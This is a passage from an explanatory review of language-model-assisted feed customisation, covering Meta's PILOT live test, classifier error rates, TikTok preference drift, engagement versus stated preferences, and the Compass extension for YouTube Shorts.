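| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Battery report |

The request and the model's interpretation of it are the same in every row. The battery report comes first only if α is above about 0.31, and the user doesn't set α. Xu and colleagues don't give a value for α or for the removal threshold.

The engagement term alone is unlikely to reflect the user's request. Xu and colleagues tested this with two of the platform's ordinary predictions, the probabilities that a user will tap "Show More" or "Show Less". For each prediction, they compared the 90th percentile, the value that nine in ten posts fall below, between posts that matched the user's profile and posts that didn't. The "Show Less" values were close, at 0.208 for matching posts and 0.199 for the others. The "Show More" values differed more, at 0.289 and 0.212, but that prediction still separated the two groups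 poorly. If α is small, the ranking therefore changes little.

A request for less can also affect the feed more strongly than a request for more, because it can remove a post outright. A request for more brings in some new posts and raises their scores, but they still have to compete with everything else. PILOT treats "no football" as an exclusion and "less football" as a negative weight, whereas a fixed threshold could remove all football in both cases. However, the profile records how strongly the user feels, so the model might score a mild dislike just above the threshold.

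### A live test with ready-made reasons

Xu and colleagues tested the system for several months on randomly chosen adult users in the United States and Canada. To keep interface differences from affecting the result, they let these users give feedback only by tapping short options, not by writing requests. The control group had the ordinary ranking and fixed options such as "spam". The test group also had options that a language model had written for the particular post, such as ones naming a subtopic or a style.

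People chose the tailored options 76% of the time and the fixed ones 24%, although both kinds looked the same and appeared equally often. This fits the earlier cases, where people who couldn't describe what was wrong with a post could often recognise a good description of it. The result may also just mean that few of the posts were spam.

In another part of the test, users got the new options but the ranking did not change. The table shows changes compared with the ordinary system, and asterisks mark those that were statistically significant.

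| | New options only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on the options | +3.30%* | +2.90%* |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70%* |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74%* |
| Use of new interests | −0.029% | +0.16%* |

People said more about what they wanted when they had better options, but they saw fewer posts they disliked only when the ranking used what they said. The test was large and randomized, so this is good evidence that the system did something useful.

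The 2.74% fall in dislikes, about 27 fewer for every 1,000, could reflect a much larger effect on the people who used the options. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that only a limited share of users give feedback at all, and the others get much the same feed as before. If the people who used the options were responsible for one dislike in ten, a 27% fall among them would reduce dislikes by 2.7% overall. The real share could be quite different, and they don't report the effect on those users separately.

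A filter that removes too much would also reduce dislikes, because people can't dislike a post they never see. The small rise in the use of new interests suggests that the feed didn't become much narrower, but it doesn't show how many of the removed posts users would have liked.

Nobody in the test typed a request, so the test can't show how well the system handles typed requests. Tapping "less celebrity gossip" under a post is easier than thinking of the phrase, and the phrase is also easier for the system to handle because its own language model wrote it.

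### How 95.8% accuracy can go with 75% recall

The model that scores posts was 95.8% accurate on 1,029 examples labelled by people, with a precision of 75.6% and a recall of 74.7%. Accuracy was much higher than the other two figures because few of the posts matched the user's profile. The percentages imply that 87 posts matched, of which the model found 65 and missed 22, and that it wrongly marked another 21 as matches.

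| | Matched the profile | Didn't match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model found a match | 65 | 21 | 86 |
| Model found no match | 22 | 921 | 943 |
| Total | 87 | 942 | 1,029 |

The model was right 986 times out of 1,029 (65 + 921), or 95.8%. But 921 of those were posts that had nothing to do with the profile, and most of them were probably easy to classify. As with the muted word "strike", doing nothing would have scored well, since a program that always returned "no match" would have been right 91.5% of the time.

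The abstract's higher accuracy figure, 98.85%, comes from examples labelled by other language models, and precision and recall on those examples were also only about 79%. Xu and colleagues report that those models agreed with people 96% of the time on a separate set. But if matches were as rare in that set as they are in the table, most of the agreement could have come from posts that obviously didn't match.

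Part of the problem is that scoring has to be fast. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024 that they trained further for this task, and it scores a list of posts in about a third of a second. They also tried the much larger Llama 3 70B without extra training. It was slightly more precise, at 78.2%, but it found only 49.4% of the matches, and it was too slow and needed too much memory to run every time someone opened the app. Bonsai could use GPT-4o on every post because it had only 15 users. Without the extra training, the small model's precision was only 32.3%, and its accuracy, 87.0%, was lower than it would have been if it had always answered "no match". Faster hardware and better small models will probably reduce these errors further.

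The labels won't fix a profile that leaves something out. They record whether a post matches the written profile, not whether the user wanted to see it, so a user could be unhappy even if the score were perfect. The ratings of Bonsai's feeds had the same limitation.

### Unclear, misread or outweighed

Suppose the user who asked for tech news without AI hype finds little tech news and many posts about AI the next day. The cause could be the request itself, how the model interpreted it, or how much weight the platform gave it.

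The request may leave unclear whether a post saying that AI has proved a famous theorem counts as hype. One reader would call it the most important tech news of the week, while another has seen forty posts like it and wants no more. If the user hasn't said which they are, even a stronger model has to guess. A follow-up question about that post could clarify what the user wants.

A misreading is different, because almost anyone would understand what the user meant. The model might shorten "avoid AI hype" to "less AI" when it updates the profile, and then remove a dry report on the electricity use of data centres. Or the profile might be correct, but the model might still rank the report lower because it mentions AI several times. The user could correct the first mistake by reading and editing the profile, but correcting the second would require a better model or more information about each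 post.

Even if the request is clear and the model reads it correctly, α, the weight given to the request in ranking, may be so low that celebrity videos still fill the top of the feed. Rewording the request would then help little, but the user can't know this and will quite likely blame the wording and try again.

All three can produce the same feed. The explanations attached to posts help a little. If a post about a pop star's new phone is labeled "Because you asked for more tech news", the user can see that the system has interpreted "tech news" more broadly than they meant. But a missing post has no explanation, and a celebrity video that the system chose for its predicted engagement has nothing to do with the request.

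There is a reasonable case for giving predicted engagement some weight. "Tech news" covers thousands of posts a day, most of which would bore any given reader, and past behaviour is a fairly good guide to which ones wouldn't. With α at 1, the top of the feed might be full of posts that are clearly about technology but not worth reading. A high α would also give more weight to the model's mistakes, and about a quarter of the matches it found in the test were wrong. But a platform that earns money from the time people spend on it also has a financial reason to prefer a low α, and users cannot tell which reasons determined the value.

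Shape Your Feed lets users change the contents of their profile, but Meta decides how much the profile counts. MySky, a system from September 2026, shows users how their feed is scored and lets them change the scoring. A user who could see both parts of the battery report's score would know that the system had interpreted the request correctly but that predicted engagement had outweighed it. They could then give the request more weight instead of rewriting it.

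Participants in the PILOT studies could see the calculation for each post, but two of them still didn't know how far to move a weight. A platform could avoid the numbers by showing users the same posts in two orders, one with a low α and one with a higher α, and asking which they prefer, as Popowski and colleagues did with their two feeds.

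## Preferences that change during use: Compass on YouTube Shorts

Even a request with the right wording and weight can stop working after a few months. Someone who asks for beginners' running videos in March may be running ten kilometres by September and find those videos boring. The supply of posts changes too. In 2022, a request for cat videos would have brought up mostly real cats, but now it also matches AI-generated ones. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates from published counts that AI video services produce at least 6.2 billion videos a year, though not all are public.

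In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) collected TikTok histories from 100 people and used a model to sort the videos into 100 groups by content. On a typical day, people spent about half their viewing time on their top five groups, but over about six months, their top five made up only 22%. People can watch only what TikTok offers them, so the histories can't show whether their interests changed or the recommendations did. Either way, a list of topics based on one day's viewing would probably be a poor match for what someone watches over the next few months.

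### How watching retrains the feed

Viewing also changes the mix of posts a rule applies to. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested this with automated TikTok accounts. One account searched for cooking, watched 25 of the results, and scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching only those about cooking. Of those 200 videos, 89 were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything.

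The team then copied one cooking account's viewing history to several new accounts, so they started out alike. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them, and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not interested".

Suppose a user also has a filter that catches 90% of cooking videos and wrongly hides 5% of everything else. As with the filter for political posts, its precision depends on how common the unwanted videos are. Precision is about 89% when cooking videos make up 30.5% of the feed, but only 47% when they make up 4.75%. More than half of what the filter hides is then something else, even though the user still dislikes cooking videos and the filter's error rates haven't changed.

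In all five runs, accounts that had skipped cooking for 200 videos and then began watching it again got significantly more cooking than accounts that kept skipping it. After "Not interested", this recovery happened in two runs out of five. Recovery suits somebody who has taken up cooking again. Kaplan and colleagues also tested sports betting, where the feed recovered less often. A person trying to give up gambling might watch a betting video in a weak moment, and the viewing alone doesn't show TikTok whether they have changed their mind.

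### What people say and what they do

A stated preference is what people say they want when asked, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from their behaviour. If a gambler asks for no betting videos and then watches them, the revealed preference conflicts with the stated one.

Behaviour is a useful guide because it takes no extra effort from the user and can reveal tastes they can't describe, such as a sense of humour. Users' answers to questions about their preferences can also depend on the wording, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), developers largely turned away from users' ratings because ratings were worse at predicting what users would do. Past behaviour has an obvious advantage in predicting future behaviour, but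 this doesn't show that people are glad they watched what they watched.

Many people seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection. In this model, users can have long sessions that give them very little, and a platform can keep raising engagement until users suddenly quit.

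In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well a behaviour-based feed gave people what they said they wanted. They studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, collecting for each the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in mixed order and said, for each one, whether they wanted more like it.

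They rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher. If you picked one tweet at random from each set, the engagement-ranked one would get the better rating roughly 52% of the time. They rated engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, which makes the figure about 45%. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site.

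Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that each person rated best. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps than the engagement feed. But hostility fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A reader might be happy with that change even though it would disappoint somebody hoping to reduce political division.

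Replies are a more misleading guide to what users value than likes or reposts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the stated values of American X users with the values expressed in posts they engaged with. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average, probably because people also reply to posts that infuriate them. X's published code once gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said X no longer favours replies in this way.

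### Questions about uncertain videos

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that helps people revise their stated preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts. The extension asks users about videos as they come up, which an interview held before the feed exists can't do because some of those videos haven't been made yet.

The user types a short title for a preference and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". A language model, GPT-5.2, expands the title into a rubric of up to five bullet points. A smaller model describes each upcoming video from its title, tags, other data and three still images. Compass then compares the embeddings of the video and the preference, much as PILOT does with topic tags. If the similarity is near the threshold for a match, Compass may ask the user about the video. The labelling tool in the gun-control experiment chose comments in a similar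 way.

Barua and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary user, Alice, who wants more "scientific fun facts". The first rubric includes short clips about surprising science phenomena. While scrolling, she comes across a video about human culture, and Compass can't determine whether it fits the rubric. Compass asks whether she wants more videos like this. She says yes, and it adds facts about human culture to the rubric.

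Later, Compass shows Alice a summary of the ten matching videos that have appeared in the past 48 hours, many of them about the humanities. She realises that she enjoys history too and adds "History Facts" herself. The preference now covers videos that a literal reading of "scientific" in its title would exclude. She didn't have to foresee this when she wrote the title, because she could judge the culture video when it appeared.

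Compass also changes the feed. If fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it searches YouTube for matching videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube will recommend more like them. If that doesn't work quickly enough, it inserts matching videos directly. It removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user sees them.

### Ten days with 15 people

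Eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version, for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. The simpler version steered the feed when a user created a "See More" preference, and again only if the user pressed a button. It hid videos matching "Avoid" preferences, but it didn't prompt users with questions while they watched.

Both groups created about ten preferences per person. Compass users then made 92 refinements (11.50 per person), while the comparison group made one (0.14 per person). One person in the comparison group forgot that the system existed. Compass users made 76 of their 92 refinements by marking a video as a good or bad example, and only ten by changing the text by hand.

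The comparison group doesn't seem to have had a way to add examples, so the study's design produced much of this gap. Excluding examples, Compass users made 16 changes, or two each, which is far fewer than 11.50 but still many more than 0.14.

People swiped past most notifications, answering 35 of the 104 questions about uncertain videos. They said that the video matched in 19 cases and that it didn't in 16. This nearly even split suggests that the videos Compass asked about really were borderline. But Compass never asked about an uncertain match for an "Avoid" preference. Barua and colleagues attribute this to users having fewer of these preferences and to a threshold that was probably too strict. So if someone's "memes" preference hid a video they would have enjoyed, Compass didn't ask them about it.

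### What the 49.3% measures

On average, 49.3% of the videos that Compass users watched matched at least one of their "See More" preferences, compared with 20.3% in the other group. These videos took up 58.7% of Compass users' viewing time, compared with 21.0% in the other group. The study had so few participants that the 29-point gap in the share of videos is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 48 points based on the reported averages and spreads. Barua and colleagues recruited participants through personal connections and assigned them alternately to the two groups. All but one participant were aged 18 to 24.

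A program, not the participants, decided which videos matched. To treat both groups alike, it expanded each preference's title with a language model and ignored any examples the user had added. In Alice's case, it would have looked for "scientific fun facts" and might not have counted the history videos she asked for later. So the measure can't show whether her corrections made Compass better at recognising what she wanted.

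The automatic steering is the more likely explanation for most of the gap. Compass simulated viewing 21.5 times per person, compared with 5.9 in the comparison group, and inserted 107 videos in total. For Compass users, matching videos were already common at the start, and their share stayed level as the refinements accumulated. The comparison group's share rose by about six points a session but was still lower at the end.

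One Compass user did say that early mismatches became less common and that the feed got "dramatically better" by the second or third session. The refinements may have helped in ways the measure didn't capture, perhaps by improving the searches for new videos. A third group with automatic steering but no questions would help show whether they did. Xu and colleagues tested the reverse and found that better feedback options alone didn't significantly improve the feed.

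### Titles, rubrics and examples

Barua and colleagues separately tested how well different descriptions of a preference identified matching videos. After the study, participants judged whether videos fitted the titles of preferences they had written. The final test used 408 preference-video pairs, 92 of which were matches. The counts in the table were calculated from the reported precision and recall.

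| Description of the preference | Matches found (of 92) | Wrong videos picked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 69 | 20 | 0.762 |
| Rubric written from the title | 54 | 14 | 0.675 |
| Title and two example videos | 63 | 4 | 0.792 |
| Rubric written from the title and two examples | 61 | 14 | 0.731 |

Expanding the title into a rubric made matching worse, mainly for broad titles. For example, the model expanded "lifestyle" to include sleep hygiene and stress management, which a person who wrote that title may not have had in mind. Adding two examples to the title cut the wrong picks from 20 to 4 but also slightly reduced the number of matches found. Adding only one example lowered F1 to 0.731.

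Alice's longer rubric would not necessarily be worse than her title. The language model wrote the rubrics in this test, so they didn't include changes that participants had made by hand. Participants also saw only the title when they judged the videos, which gave the title an advantage. The team chose the threshold for each description using the same videos they tested it on, so the scores are probably somewhat too high, and small differences between them may not appear on other videos.

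Compass kept the rubrics because users can read and edit them. A title with two examples may match videos better than a rubric, but users have to guess what Compass has learned from the examples.

### Does asking change the answer?

Compass might also change what people want by suggesting new preferences. Of the 80 preferences users created, 18 came from the 67 suggestions Compass made. As in the feed interviews, an accepted suggestion could reflect an old interest or a new one. Either way, Compass then brought the user more videos on the subject, which could strengthen the interest.

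Research on other behaviour suggests that questions alone usually have a small effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests in which researchers asked people whether they intended or expected to do something. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, which would raise the number of people who do it from 50 in 100 to about 60. A later review of health behaviour, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found effects of 0.14 for students and 0.05 for others, which would raise the number from 50 to about 56 and 52. These studies covered behaviours such as flossing and giving blood. Compass asks repeatedly and then acts on the answers, so its effect could be larger.

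Preferences would also change without Compass. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) distinguish such natural changes from those a recommender causes, and propose comparing how a user's preferences develop with how they would have developed without the recommender. Nobody can observe both for the same person, but an experiment could compare groups. One group would answer Compass's questions while the system ignored the answers, and another would get no questions. If the two groups wanted noticeably different videos a month later, the questions themselves would have changed what people wanted.
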